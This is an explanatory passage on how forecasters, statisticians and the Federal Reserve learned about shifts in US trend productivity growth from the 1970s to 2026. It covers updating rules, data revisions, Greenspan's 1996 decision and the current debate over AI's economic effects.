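US productivity growth picked up in about 1996, but most forecasters did not raise their long-run estimates by much until 2000. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates of trend productivity growth (the lasting rate beneath the year-to-year swings) that economists published each January or February. The estimates come from the Congressional Budget Office, which makes them to project government revenue; the Council of Economic Advisers, which makes them for the president's annual economic report; and a survey of professional forecasters.

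| Estimated trend growth of labour productivity, % a year | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Professional forecasters (average) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

By early 1999 productivity had been growing quickly for three years, and the Council had raised its estimate by 0.1 points. Over the next two years all three estimates rose by 0.8 to 1.0 points.

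Individual economists changed their estimates in much the same way. In 1997 Alan Blinder put trend productivity growth at 1.1%, in line with the average over the previous 23 years. Robert Gordon estimated 1.85% in 1999, 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003. Gordon doubted that computers had transformed the economy, so economists could agree that the trend had risen but disagree about why.

The three estimates rose together, but the gap between the highest and the lowest was 0.4 points in both 1995 and 2001. Different definitions explain part of that gap. The survey question referred to "productivity" without specifying a measure, and productivity in the whole business sector, including farms, had grown about 0.2 points a year faster than in the nonfarm sector, which the other two estimates covered.

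All three estimates fell after the 2001 recession, to 2.1 or 2.2% in early 2002. Productivity kept growing quickly. The professional forecasters had raised their estimate to 2.6% by 2004, but the two government bodies left theirs unchanged.

### The slowdown of the 1970s

Economists had been just as slow to recognise the earlier slowdown, which they now date to 1973. The Council estimated trend growth at 2.8% in 1970 and 1971, then lowered its estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. The economist George Perry was still very optimistic about the trend in 1977. Edge and colleagues report that academic economists began to agree on the slowdown only in the late 1970s.

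The Council soon became more optimistic. From 1983 it regularly published projections of productivity growth in nonfarm business, starting at 2.1%. The projection stayed at or above 1.8% until 1992, when the Council cut it to 1.4%. Some of this optimism made sense in 1983, because productivity usually grows quickly after a recession and the projections covered only six to nine years, but it is harder to explain in 1990. The president's advisers may also have preferred optimistic figures, since faster growth makes a budget easier to balance. The Council spent most of the 1980s expecting a recovery that did not come, while economists were starting to ask why computers had not produced one.

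### A rule for changing an estimate

Changing an estimate slowly can be reasonable. Annual productivity growth swings so much that one good year tells a forecaster little about the trend. Edge and colleagues described the problem with a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (observed growth − old estimate)

The gain is the fraction of each surprise that a forecaster treats as lasting rather than temporary. Edge and colleagues used a gain of 0.115 a year as their main case. If the old estimate is 1.5% and productivity then grows 3%, that gain raises the estimate to 1.5 + 0.115 × 1.5, or about 1.67%.

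If growth stays at 3%, the gap between the estimate and the truth shrinks by 11.5% each year, so half of it closes in about 5.7 years and 90% in almost 19.

The rule comes from a statistical method called the Kalman filter. It is the best possible rule if the trend drifts by a small random amount every year and other random swings hide it. The right gain then depends only on the relative size of the two:

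gain = (φ/2) × (√(1 + 4/φ) − 1)

Here φ is the variance of the yearly changes in the trend divided by the variance of the temporary swings in growth. A gain of 0.115 corresponds to a φ of about 0.015, so the typical yearly change in the trend is about an eighth the size of the typical temporary swing. If the trend moved more, or the swings were smaller, a forecaster should respond more strongly.

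Edge and colleagues applied the rule to the productivity figures that economists had at the time. It gives 1.3% for 1995, 1.0% for 1997, 1.4% for 1999, 1.9% for 2000 and 2.2% for 2001. The rule's estimates closely follow the professional forecasters' average, including its falls in 1997 and 2002. A gain of about 0.10 fits the survey best. The rule also matches the Council's estimates in the late 1970s reasonably well.

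So forecasters changed their estimates about as fast as someone would who knew only the past figures and assumed that trends rarely change much. This doesn't prove that they used the rule, since they used many methods, some of which drew on much more than past productivity. The rule fits less well for the years between the two episodes. From 1983 to 1991 the Council's projections were 0.4 to 1.0 points above the rule's estimates, so forecasters don't always follow the data even at this slow pace.

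### Two forecasters with the same data

Nobody knows the right gain. Edge and colleagues took 0.115 from an estimate by James Stock and Mark Watson based on the growth of national output. They also tried 0.08, and 0.22 from another published study. The margins of error were very wide, and one study could not rule out a gain of zero, which would mean the trend never changes.

Suppose several forecasters all start at 1.5%. The trend then rises to 3%, and productivity grows by exactly 3% every year. Their estimates depend on their gains:

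| Years of 3% growth | Gain of 0.08 | Gain of 0.115 | Gain of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

After four years, the slowest forecaster's estimate is about 1.9% and the fastest's is about 2.4%, though both started with the same estimate and saw the same data. The difference keeps growing until the seventh year, even though both estimates are moving towards the true value.

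The faster forecaster is right in this example because the trend did rise. If growth had risen for four years and then fallen back, the slower forecaster would have made the smaller mistake. Edge and colleagues found that, in both decades, a gain of 0.22 produced estimates that swung more than the published ones. With that gain, the estimate would have reached 2.6% in early 2001 and dropped to 2.2% a year later.

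Businesses and households may also have been slow to recognise the change. Edge and colleagues permanently raised trend productivity growth in a model economy. When everyone in the model recognised the change immediately, they expected to be much richer and wanted to spend more straight away. Interest rates rose, and investment and hours of work fell sharply. When people instead learned gradually, with a gain of 0.115, they at first thought the faster growth was temporary. Investment and employment then grew for years and interest rates rose slowly, much as they did in the late 1990s. Government budgets and the business cycle also affected interest rates in those years, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

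### How many years of evidence does it take?

The rule estimates the trend but not how confident a forecaster should be that it has changed. One can work that out by comparing two possibilities: the trend is still 1.5%, or it has risen to 3%. Suppose growth in any one year typically misses the trend by 1.5 points (the standard deviation), which is as large as the shift itself. This is realistic, since Edge and colleagues report that the noise and the shift were about equal in both the 1970s and the 1990s.

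A year in which productivity grows by exactly 3% is only somewhat more likely if the trend has risen than if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, each such year multiplies the odds that the trend has risen by about 1.65.

It is easier to add than to multiply, so statisticians use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% is 0 on this scale, 90% is 2.20 and 5% is −2.94. If the trend really has risen, each year adds on average

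(size of the shift)² ÷ (2 × noise²) = 1.5² ÷ (2 × 1.5²) = 0.5

Someone who starts at 50% therefore needs about 4.4 years of average evidence to reach 90% (2.20 units ÷ 0.5 per year). Someone who starts at 5% needs about 10.3 years (5.14 units ÷ 0.5 per year).

| Years of 3% growth | Starts at 50% | Starts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 13% |
| 4 | 88% | 28% |
| 6 | 95% | 51% |
| 8 | 98% | 74% |
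| 10 | 99% | 89% |

Either 5% or 50% would have been a reasonable starting estimate in 1996. Productivity had grown slowly for more than twenty years and earlier hopes of a revival had not been met, so 5% was defensible. Someone impressed by the spending on computers might well have said 50%. If the count runs from the beginning of 1996, a person who started at 5% would have reached 90% in 2006, after productivity growth had slowed again.

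Most of the calculation's assumptions make learning look easier than it was. It assumes that both people know the two possible trends, the size of the noise and the date on which the trend would have changed, that the trend changes at most once, and that the figures are correct when first published. It also assumes that one lucky year does not make another more likely, although in a boom it often does. However, the two people look only at annual productivity growth, and other evidence could help them learn faster.

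The 4.4 and 10.3 years are also only averages. Even if the trend has risen, there is about a one in six chance that four years of data will fit the old trend better. Both figures depend heavily on how far annual growth strays from the trend. Halving that noise would quadruple the evidence per year, so the two people would need about 1.1 and 2.6 years.

### Economists were working from the wrong figures

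Forecasters in the 1990s had another reason not to raise their estimates, which is that the figures they had showed no acceleration. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, a speech by the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, recalls that official productivity data in the mid-1990s showed little effect from businesses' growing investment in computers. Edge and colleagues give the growth rates as the government had published them by each January:

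| Growth of output per hour in | As of January 1997, % | As of January 1999, % | As of January 2000, % | As of January 2004, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1995 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 1996 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 1997 | – | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 1998 | – | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1999 | – | – | 2.8 | 2.7 |

According to the data available in January 1997, productivity had grown more slowly in the two latest years than its average over the previous twenty. Forecasters who lowered their estimates that winter were responding sensibly to the data. Two years later, revisions had raised the growth figure for 1996 from 0.7% to 2.5%.

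A data revision is a later change to a published statistic. Some revisions come from fuller information, such as tax returns and business censuses that arrive after the first estimate. Others come from new definitions. The best-known example from this period is the October 1999 decision to count software as investment.

Before then, the national accounts treated most software that companies bought as something used up in making other products, like electricity or paper. The accounts leave such purchases out of national output to avoid counting the same output twice. They include machines as investment because machines last for years. Software also lasts for years, but the accounts counted it as investment only if manufacturers had built it into the equipment they sold.

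A hypothetical economy produces $1,000 of goods other than software one year and $1,020 the next, at constant prices. Its companies also buy $10 of software in the first year and $12 in the second. Output grows 2% under the old definition, which leaves out the software. Counting it under the new definition raises output from $1,010 to $1,032, or about 2.2%. If hours of work don't change, productivity growth is also about 0.2 percentage points higher under the new definition, although nobody is doing anything differently.

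The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* (2000) explains how the agency made the change. Business and government spending on software had grown from about $10 billion in 1979 to $159 billion in 1998. Only 26% of that was packaged software, such as word processors, while 40% was custom software and 34% was software that organisations had written for themselves. Software written in-house is not sold, so statisticians valued it by what it cost to produce, mostly programmers' pay. They assumed that programmers had little scope to become more efficient at writing it, because each program tends to be a one-off. By this method, the price of software that businesses wrote for themselves rose about 4% a year between 1959 and 1998, while the price of packaged software fell about 10% a year. The new accounts therefore still could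 not show whether programmers had become more productive.

The well-known software change accounts for only a quarter to a half of the 1999 revision to output growth. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd quarter 1999 (advance); Revised Estimates, 1959-99* (1999) raised average growth between early 1991 and mid-1999 by 0.4 points, from 3.1% to 3.5% a year. In its later paper, the agency attributed 0.15 to 0.20 points of annual growth in 1989–98 to software. The St. Louis Fed (1999) had estimated roughly 0.1 points.

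The rest came from better price indexes, newer source data and a new measure of bank output that counted services such as cash-machine transactions and electronic transfers. Economists had offered poor banking figures as one explanation for the paradox, and correcting them raised measured growth.

The changes in method made the acceleration look smaller. They added 0.4 percentage points a year to output growth in 1987–94 but only 0.2 points in 1995–98, according to figures in the president's economic report for 2000, which Edge and colleagues cite. One reason is that the figures for 1995 onward already used the better consumer price indexes.

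Some of the jump in forecasters' estimates in early 2000 was therefore a change of definition. In the autumn 1999 Survey of Professional Forecasters, respondents said the revision had changed their long-run estimates by about 0.2 points on average. Their average estimate of trend productivity growth rose by 0.7 points between early 1999 and early 2000. If the 0.2 points apply to productivity, about half a point of that rise was a real change of mind, based on another strong year and corrected figures for earlier years.

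### Would better data have been enough?

Edge and colleagues also applied their rule to the figures as they stood in February 2004, as if forecasters in the 1990s had known them. The rule then gives 1.7% for 1997 instead of 1.0%, with no false decline, but still only 1.9% for 2000. Better data would have raised forecasters' starting point and removed the jump, but their estimates would have risen by just 0.2 percentage points in the five years from 1995.

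Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, studied this question with almost three decades of published multifactor productivity figures and more than five decades of labour productivity figures. They used successive versions of each figure, from the first release to the latest, to separate two reasons why an estimate of the trend in a given year changes later. Statisticians may revise the figure for that year, or productivity in the following years may show whether that year's figure was part of a lasting change.

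Revisions to labour productivity growth are large. The typical difference between the first and latest figures for a year is 63% of the typical variation in the first figures. Productivity is especially prone to revision because statisticians calculate it from output and hours, and errors in either can affect it. Revisions made more than five years after the first release are still typically about two thirds as large as the total revision.

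Even so, Goto and colleagues found that later observations reduced uncertainty more than revisions did. They measured uncertainty by the variance of the error in the estimated trend, starting from what someone would know before any figures for the year came out:

| Uncertainty about the trend in a given year, % of the original | Labour productivity | Multifactor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first figure for that year | 97 | 92 |
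| After the first figure | 81 | 87 |
| After every revision of that figure | 67 | 78 |
| After twelve years of data | 26 | 36 |

The first row is below 100 because the calculation treats the model's parameters as known from that point on. For labour productivity, the first figure and all its revisions remove 30 percentage points of the uncertainty, and the following years remove another 41. The difference is much greater for multifactor productivity, where the first figure and its revisions remove 14 points and the following years remove 42.

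The reason is the same as in the Bayesian example. Even if a figure of 3% for one year is perfectly accurate, that year could be a good one in a slow decade, and only later years can rule that out. After twelve years, 26% of the original variance remains, so the margin of error is still about half its original width. Goto and colleagues conclude that faster and more accurate statistics would help less and less. They also found that estimates made at the time showed changes in the trend a few years late and, around recessions, sometimes showed changes that hadn't happened.

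Their model's estimates change little after about five years, but official estimates have changed much later. The Congressional Budget Office first estimated that underlying multifactor productivity grew 1.3% in 1999. In revisions published in 2021, it put the figure at 2.6% or more. The underlying rate excludes the effects of booms and recessions, so the estimate depends on how far the Office thinks output exceeded its sustainable level that year. For 2000, Goto and colleagues compared the Office's changing estimates with the official figures for actual productivity growth, which had changed much less. They infer that the Office had mostly changed its view of how much of that year's growth was temporary, the question that had divided Gordon from his critics.

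### Evidence from wages and spending

Other statistics could shorten the wait if they respond to lasting changes in productivity but not to temporary ones. James Kahn and Robert Rich, then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tried using consumer spending and workers' pay, both per hour of work. Economic theory suggests that over long periods these grow at about the same rate as productivity. A company that gets extra work out of its staff for a few months raises output per hour but is unlikely to raise their pay permanently. Households also have less reason to spend more if they expect a gain to disappear.

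In Kahn and Rich's model, the economy is always in one of two regimes, with fast or slow trend growth, and occasionally switches between them. They use the three series and a measure of the business cycle to calculate the probability that the economy is in the fast regime. Such a model suits a trend that changes rarely and abruptly, unlike the updating rule, which suits one that drifts. In their 2003 paper, they found that productivity data alone were not enough to identify a change of regime and that the other series were crucial.

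The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) puts the slow and fast growth trends at 1.3% and 3.0% a year and dates the changes between them to 1973, 1997 and 2005. It also reruns the model on the data that economists had each August. The probability of fast growth had clearly risen with the August 1998 data, and with the August 1999 data it was almost the same as with today's. The Council of Economic Advisers had estimated a trend of only 1.3% in January 1999, and the October revision was still to come. Someone using the model would therefore have recognised the 1997 change within about two years, before most published estimates reflected it.

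No one could have used the model at the time, though, because Kahn and Rich developed it after they knew that growth had revived. They could also choose data series that showed the revival. Their 2003 paper suggested that the method would have detected the change within a single quarter, which now looks too optimistic. The slowdown after 2004 is a fairer test because the model already existed, and the model passed it. Its estimated probability of fast growth had fallen distinctly with the August 2006 data, and a year later it was close to today's estimate.

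The model has also given false alarms, mainly around major turning points such as the 2007–09 recession. During the pandemic it briefly indicated faster growth as employment collapsed and then recovered. The Cleveland Fed therefore advises waiting for several more quarters of data before drawing a firm conclusion from any change in the probability.

The 2025 article estimated a 41% probability that the economy was in the fast regime, based on data through the third quarter of 2024. With the data available in August 2024, the model had still indicated slow growth. Most of the increase came from a revision of the national accounts that September, not from the additional quarter of data. The revision raised annual growth since 2019 by 0.21 percentage points for productivity, 0.35 for pay and 0.28 for consumer spending. The changes to pay and spending may have mattered more than the change to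 productivity. Kahn and Rich have continued to update the model, and Daly cited their January 2026 update to support the view that uses of AI before ChatGPT had not produced sustained productivity gains.

The San Francisco Fed uses a different regime-switching model and runs it separately on each kind of productivity. With data through the end of 2025, the probability of fast growth was 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on multifactor productivity. The bank's economists also reran the model on data ending in 1997 to see how it would have performed in the 1990s. Both probabilities were rising, and labour productivity again gave the higher one, but neither showed clearly that a lasting surge had begun. That test used today's revised figures, so anyone running the model in 1997 would have been even less certain.

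## How did Alan Greenspan decide before the statistics moved?

Forecasters could wait for better data, but the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had to set interest rates in the meantime. On 24 September 1996 its rate-setting group, the Federal Open Market Committee, voted 11 to 1 to leave rates unchanged. According to the *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (1996), unemployment had fallen to 5.1% and pay was rising faster than the year before. That combination had usually led to higher inflation.

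Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, thought this time might be different because productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed. If pay rises 4% and output per hour rises 1%, the labour cost of each unit of output rises about 3%, and companies will probably raise their prices. If output per hour rises 2.5% instead, the labour cost of each unit rises only about 1.5%, and the Fed has less reason to raise interest rates.

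### From profits to productivity

Greenspan based his view on wages, prices and profits, which he trusted more than the productivity statistics. In his July statement to Congress, *Testimony, Greenspan* (1996), he noted that pay had accelerated, though less than its past relationship with unemployment would suggest. Broad measures of inflation were edging lower, and profit margins had held up much later in the expansion than usual.

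Suppose a company sells a product for $10, of which $7 pays for labour and $3 is profit. A year later wages have risen 4%, the price has risen 2% to $10.20 and the profit has grown to $3.10. Labour now costs $7.10 per unit. If output per hour had not changed, it would have cost $7.28, so output per hour must have risen by about 2.5% (7.28 ÷ 7.10). If it had risen only 1%, the profit would have shrunk to $2.99. In general,

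productivity growth ≈ wage growth − price inflation + growth of the markup

where the markup is the price divided by the labour cost per unit. Companies have other costs too, so cheaper materials or imports could also have protected their profits.

The official accounts include wages, prices, profits and output, so the same relationship should hold among them. If it doesn't, at least one of the figures is wrong, but the calculation can't show which. Greenspan suspected the output figures because they depend on unreliable price indexes.

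The national accounts gave some support for this. They measure output once by adding up spending and again by adding up incomes. The two totals should match, but in the mid-1990s the income total was growing faster. Using incomes raised estimated productivity growth in 1990–96 from 0.9% to 1.2% a year.

### Twenty years of falling productivity

In 1996 Greenspan asked two Fed economists, Lawrence Slifman and Carol Corrado, to examine the productivity figures sector by sector. Their paper, *Decomposition of Productivity and Unit Costs* (1996), separated corporations from other businesses, which are mostly partnerships and sole proprietors. The paper is dated 18 November, but the September minutes already include its main finding.

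| Growth of output per hour, % a year | 1960–73 | 1973–80 | 1980–90 | 1990–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nonfarm business | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Corporations | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Other businesses | 4.8 | −1.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

By these figures, productivity growth at corporations hardly slowed after 1973, while productivity at other businesses went from growing very fast to falling for more than twenty years. The industry figures for 1977–94 look just as strange. Output per hour fell 1.3% a year in car repair, 1.8% in health services and 2.8% in legal services, which would mean that law firms produced 38% less per hour in 1994 than in 1977.

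Businesses that become less efficient every year should eventually go bankrupt, but these had stayed about as profitable. According to the official data, they did this by raising prices 6.7% a year from 1976, compared with 4% for corporations. Slifman and Corrado thought it more likely that the price indexes were wrong. They calculated that if productivity had stayed flat in the service industries where it was reported to be falling, national productivity would have grown nearly half a percentage point a year faster than reported, and inflation would have been lower by the same amount.

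*How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) traces the debate through the Committee's transcripts. It reports that Greenspan later described the productivity study as the key research evidence he had used against colleagues who wanted to raise rates immediately. But the study did not show that productivity growth had recently sped up. Productivity in the suspect businesses fell by 0.5% a year in both the 1980s and the 1990s, so the error may have been about the same size in both decades.

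A constant error in the statistics would not have given the Fed more room to let the economy grow without raising inflation. If the economy had always grown half a percentage point faster than reported, it had also been growing that much faster whenever inflation rose in the past. In its February 1997 report to Congress, the Fed accepted that statisticians probably understated productivity growth, but said it was less clear that the understatement was increasing. The study therefore weakened the evidence against Greenspan's view, but the evidence for it had to come from profits, prices, equipment orders and what business managers told him.

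### What his opponents could reasonably believe

Gary Stern, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, cast the only vote against holding rates. He wanted a modest increase because long periods of low unemployment had eventually led to higher inflation, and he thought it better to act early. The minutes also record the argument that waiting could force the Fed into larger and more disruptive increases later. High profit margins could absorb rising costs for a while, but if costs kept accelerating, companies would eventually raise prices however fast productivity was growing.

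Meyer, an economist who joined the Fed's board that June, writes in *Inside the FOMC* that many of the Fed's staff had similar worries. The productivity statistics supported these worries. Anderson and Kliesen (2005), in *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s*, found that the published data gave no sign of an acceleration until the third quarter of 1997 and did not clearly support one until mid-1998.

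Greenspan's opponents could also point to the 1980s, when Fed officials made much the same case as he did but productivity growth stayed slow. In 1983 several of them thought the staff's estimate of about 1% trend growth was too low. In 1984 one regional bank president reported that companies expected "extraordinarily high productivity" from their new equipment, and in 1986 a governor argued that the figures for services could not be right. When Greenspan asked in August 1992 whether the trend might now be higher than 1%, David Stockton, a senior Fed economist, reminded the Committee that the earlier optimism had been disappointed.

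That December Greenspan suggested that better software had finally let companies make full use of their computers. By March 1993 he was calling the improvement in productivity "basically real". Yet productivity hardly grew that year. By September 1996 he had been making versions of this argument for almost four years, which gave his colleagues good reason to discount it.

According to Anderson and Kliesen, most of those who voted with Greenspan did not share his view of productivity. The minutes give other reasons for waiting to raise rates: economic growth seemed to be slowing, any rise in inflation would probably be small and gradual, and financial markets might overreact to an increase. Someone who gave Greenspan only an even chance of being right could still have voted to wait, since the Fed could raise rates later if he proved wrong.

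The day after the decision, the Los Angeles Times article *In Holding Steady on Interest Rates, Fed Takes a Big Chance* raised the possibility of a different motive: that the Fed had wanted to avoid becoming an issue in that autumn's presidential election. The minutes cover only the economy, but that does not rule out a political motive.

### Was Greenspan right for the reasons he gave?

Productivity growth had picked up, and inflation stayed low for several years. Consumer prices rose only 1 to 2% a year from 1997 to early 1999, and unemployment fell below 4% in 2000. But cheap imports and falling oil prices also held inflation down, so low inflation alone doesn't prove that Greenspan was right about productivity.

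Later revisions to the data supported some of his complaints. In December 1995 he told the Committee that "the data are lousy", partly because the accounts did not treat spending on in-house training and the like as investment. Statisticians still leave out training, but in 1999 they began to count software as investment. Anderson and Kliesen's 2005 paper reports that, in the revised data, trend productivity growth in services more than doubled around 1995. Greenspan was right to distrust the figures for services, although Slifman and Corrado's long-run declines could not have shown him when growth there changed.

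Greenspan's use of share prices as evidence looks worse in hindsight. In 1992 he cited Microsoft's share price as a sign of how valuable software had become. In May 1999 he argued that investment analysts' profit forecasts were essentially forecasts of productivity growth. Those analysts expected profits to grow about 13 or 14% a year for five years, but technology shares collapsed in 2000. Investors and analysts had been hearing the same stories about a new economy as Greenspan had, so their optimism was not really independent evidence.

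Faster productivity growth can also be a reason to raise interest rates. By June 1998 Greenspan was describing how higher productivity raised expected profits and share prices, which made people feel richer and spend more. Fed staff simulated a one-percentage-point rise in productivity growth lasting ten years and found that it lowered inflation only temporarily. Demand rose immediately, but the extra output came gradually, so interest rates eventually had to rise.

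In May 1999 Alfred Broaddus, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, used this argument to call for a rate increase. He agreed that trend productivity growth was probably rising, but he expected households and businesses to borrow and spend before the extra output arrived. The Committee raised rates by a quarter point that August. Inflation still reached 3 to 4% between early 2000 and mid-2001.

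It is hard to say whether higher rates in 1996 would have prevented the share bubble. The small increase that Stern wanted would probably have made little difference, since the Fed raised rates by a quarter of a point in March 1997 and share prices kept climbing. The case for higher rates was stronger in 1998 and 1999, because spending was growing much faster than output could, even though the evidence for faster productivity growth was better by then.

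The September 1996 decision came almost two years before the published data clearly supported Greenspan's view, and more than three years before the jump in official trend estimates that Edge and colleagues documented. He could decide that early because wages, prices and profits contained information missing from the productivity statistics, and because waiting would do little harm. But this was one success by someone who had been making similar arguments since 1992, so it is weak evidence that his method would work again.

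### Kevin Warsh and AI

Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chairman in 2026, made a similar argument about AI before taking the job. He argued that AI could become a powerful force for holding down inflation (Schmedders, 2026, *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*). If AI let the economy grow faster without pushing up prices, the Fed might be able to lower interest rates.

Warsh was more cautious at a Fed conference on AI and productivity in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. As Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, he said AI could speed up innovation and keep growth well above its long-run average. But he also warned of widespread job losses, and of a fall in share prices if investments in AI did not pay off. He did not say what the Fed should do next about interest rates.

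Brown (2026) reports in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* that technology executives told the conference about major productivity gains. Greenspan had relied on similar reports from business managers. The technology executives may know about gains that don't yet appear in the statistics, but some of them sell AI.

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, thinks cutting interest rates in the hope of an AI miracle is too optimistic and aggressive. He objects that no such miracle has appeared in the data, according to *Has AI Really Raised Productivity?* (Feng, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Mihov calculates that multifactor productivity did not drive the growth in labour productivity in 2024 and 2025. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, is more hopeful about productivity.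 But he told Yicai that AI was still affecting the economy mainly through demand, with data-centre construction pushing up prices and employment.

Warsh's case also differs from Greenspan's in the evidence available. In 1996 Greenspan argued that productivity had already sped up, and he could point to steady prices and healthy profits. Warsh has mostly talked about gains to come. In October he expected them over the medium term, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Chair Warsh Says AI Could Boost US Economic Productivity* (2026). Inflation accelerated that month, and many of his colleagues signalled support for further rate increases.

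Greenspan used steady prices as evidence of productivity gains, but Warsh cannot, because inflation is rising. AI may still have raised productivity, since spending on data centres could be pushing prices up at the same time. Even if the gains are coming, Broaddus's 1999 argument would favour higher interest rates while companies are spending heavily on AI and the extra output has yet to arrive.

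## Did the paradox return, first after 2004 and then with AI?

US labour productivity grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. The later rate was about as slow as when Solow made his remark, even though smartphones, social networks and cloud computing were spreading quickly. In their 2019 paper on AI, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a similar slowdown in 28 of the 29 other countries covered by data from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Average growth in those countries fell from 2.3% a year to 1.1%.

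Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) called this a repeat of the computer paradox. They calculated that US national output would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019 if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate.

### Optimists and sceptics both guessed too high

In 2008 Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh projected that labour productivity would grow about 2.4% a year over the next decade. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the quarterly release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), puts actual growth between late 2007 and late 2019 at 1.5% a year. The two figures don't cover exactly the same part of the economy, but the gap is large. Over ten years, output per hour would rise 27% at the projected rate and 16% at the actual rate.

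Growth accounting shows where past growth came from, but projecting future growth also requires guessing how fast technology will improve. Jorgenson had warned during the boom that the faster fall in chip prices might be temporary. By 2008 Kahn and Rich's model also pointed to a slowdown.

Even Gordon's pessimistic forecast has so far proved too high. In *Revisiting U. S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century*, Gordon (2010) predicted that productivity in private nonfarm business would grow 2.05% a year in 2007–27, which he thought would bring the slowest rise in American living standards of any two decades on record. Productivity has grown about 1.8% a year since 2007.

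The recession of 2008–09 made the slowdown harder to recognise, because economists could blame weak output on weak demand. Fernald, of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, later calculated that about three quarters of the 2013 shortfall in output, measured against pre-recession estimates of its trend, came from lower potential output, so most of the missing output would not return when demand recovered. The recession doesn't explain the international slowdown either, since 28 of the 30 countries still show one when 2008 and 2009 are excluded.

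### More productive industries that were shrinking

In *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Price (2014) examined American manufacturing industries that used IT heavily. Computer makers had improved so fast that they could dominate any average, so the economists also looked at manufacturing without them. They found only limited evidence that the remaining heavy users of IT had raised productivity faster than other manufacturers, and no such evidence for the years after the late 1990s.

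They were more surprised that output had fallen in the industries that used IT heavily, relative to the rest of manufacturing. Where productivity had risen in these industries, it was because employment had fallen even faster than output. If an industry's output falls 10% while its workforce falls 15%, output per worker rises about 6%.

A technology that cuts costs should lower prices and increase sales. Competition from imports could have shrunk these industries whatever they did with computers, and the study did not cover services, where most computers were. Still, the study's result weakens the idea that IT was quietly transforming the businesses that used it, because factory output is easier to measure than most other output.

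### Were the statistics missing the gains again?

Some economists suggested that the slowdown was an illusion, because people spent hours a day on free websites and apps that added almost nothing to recorded output. As with the slowdown of the 1970s, though, measurement error could explain slower growth only if the error had become larger.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) found that the measurement error had probably become smaller. Official price indexes had missed some of the improvement in computers and communications equipment both before and after 2004. The indexes for some products had become less accurate, but the United States now made much less of this equipment, so the errors had less effect on measured output. Correcting both periods therefore made the slowdown in labour productivity larger. For example, if statisticians had missed half a percentage point of growth a year before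 2004 and a quarter of a point afterwards, the corrections would add a quarter of a point to the slowdown.

They also argued that most of the benefit of free online services belongs outside productivity statistics. Someone who finds a recipe in ten seconds instead of ten minutes is better off but has not produced anything for sale. These benefits were also too small to make up for the slowdown, even if one counted them.

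Chad Syverson (2017), an economist at the University of Chicago, calculated how much output the statistics would have to be missing to explain the slowdown. If productivity growth had not slowed, the United States would have produced at least $2.7 trillion more in 2015, or about $8,400 per person. The largest published estimate of what internet technologies were worth to consumers, beyond what they paid, was less than a third of that amount. Industries that made or serviced digital technology would have needed to grow several times as fast as recorded to account for even a modest share of the gap.

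Syverson also found that productivity growth had not slowed more in countries that made or used more digital technology. It should have if statisticians were failing to count that technology. He also compared national income with national spending, a check similar to the one Greenspan relied on in 1996. Measured income had exceeded measured output since 2004, which might mean that companies were paying workers to make things they gave away. But the gap had opened before the slowdown and came from high profits rather than wages.

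These results count strongly against mismeasured digital products as the main cause of the slowdown, because they come from different data and methods, but they do not show what did cause it. Gordon saw 1995–2004 as a brief exception to a long decline. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors thought that companies were again building unrecorded intangible capital, this time for AI. Between 2016 and 2017, the Congressional Budget Office cut its ten-year forecast of annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 1.5%.

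### Productivity has picked up, but perhaps too early

One important difference between the dispute over AI and Solow's is that productivity is no longer growing slowly. According to the BLS release, it grew 2.3% a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026. That is well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle and close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Economists now disagree about whether AI contributed to the improvement.

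The timing suggests that AI had little to do with the start of the faster productivity growth. Syverson's 2026 essay *Understanding AI and Productivity* dates that growth to mid-2022, after the swings of the pandemic had passed. ChatGPT didn't come out until that November, and companies were still spending little on AI. Americans had also been changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates since the pandemic, which could have raised productivity by moving people into more productive work.

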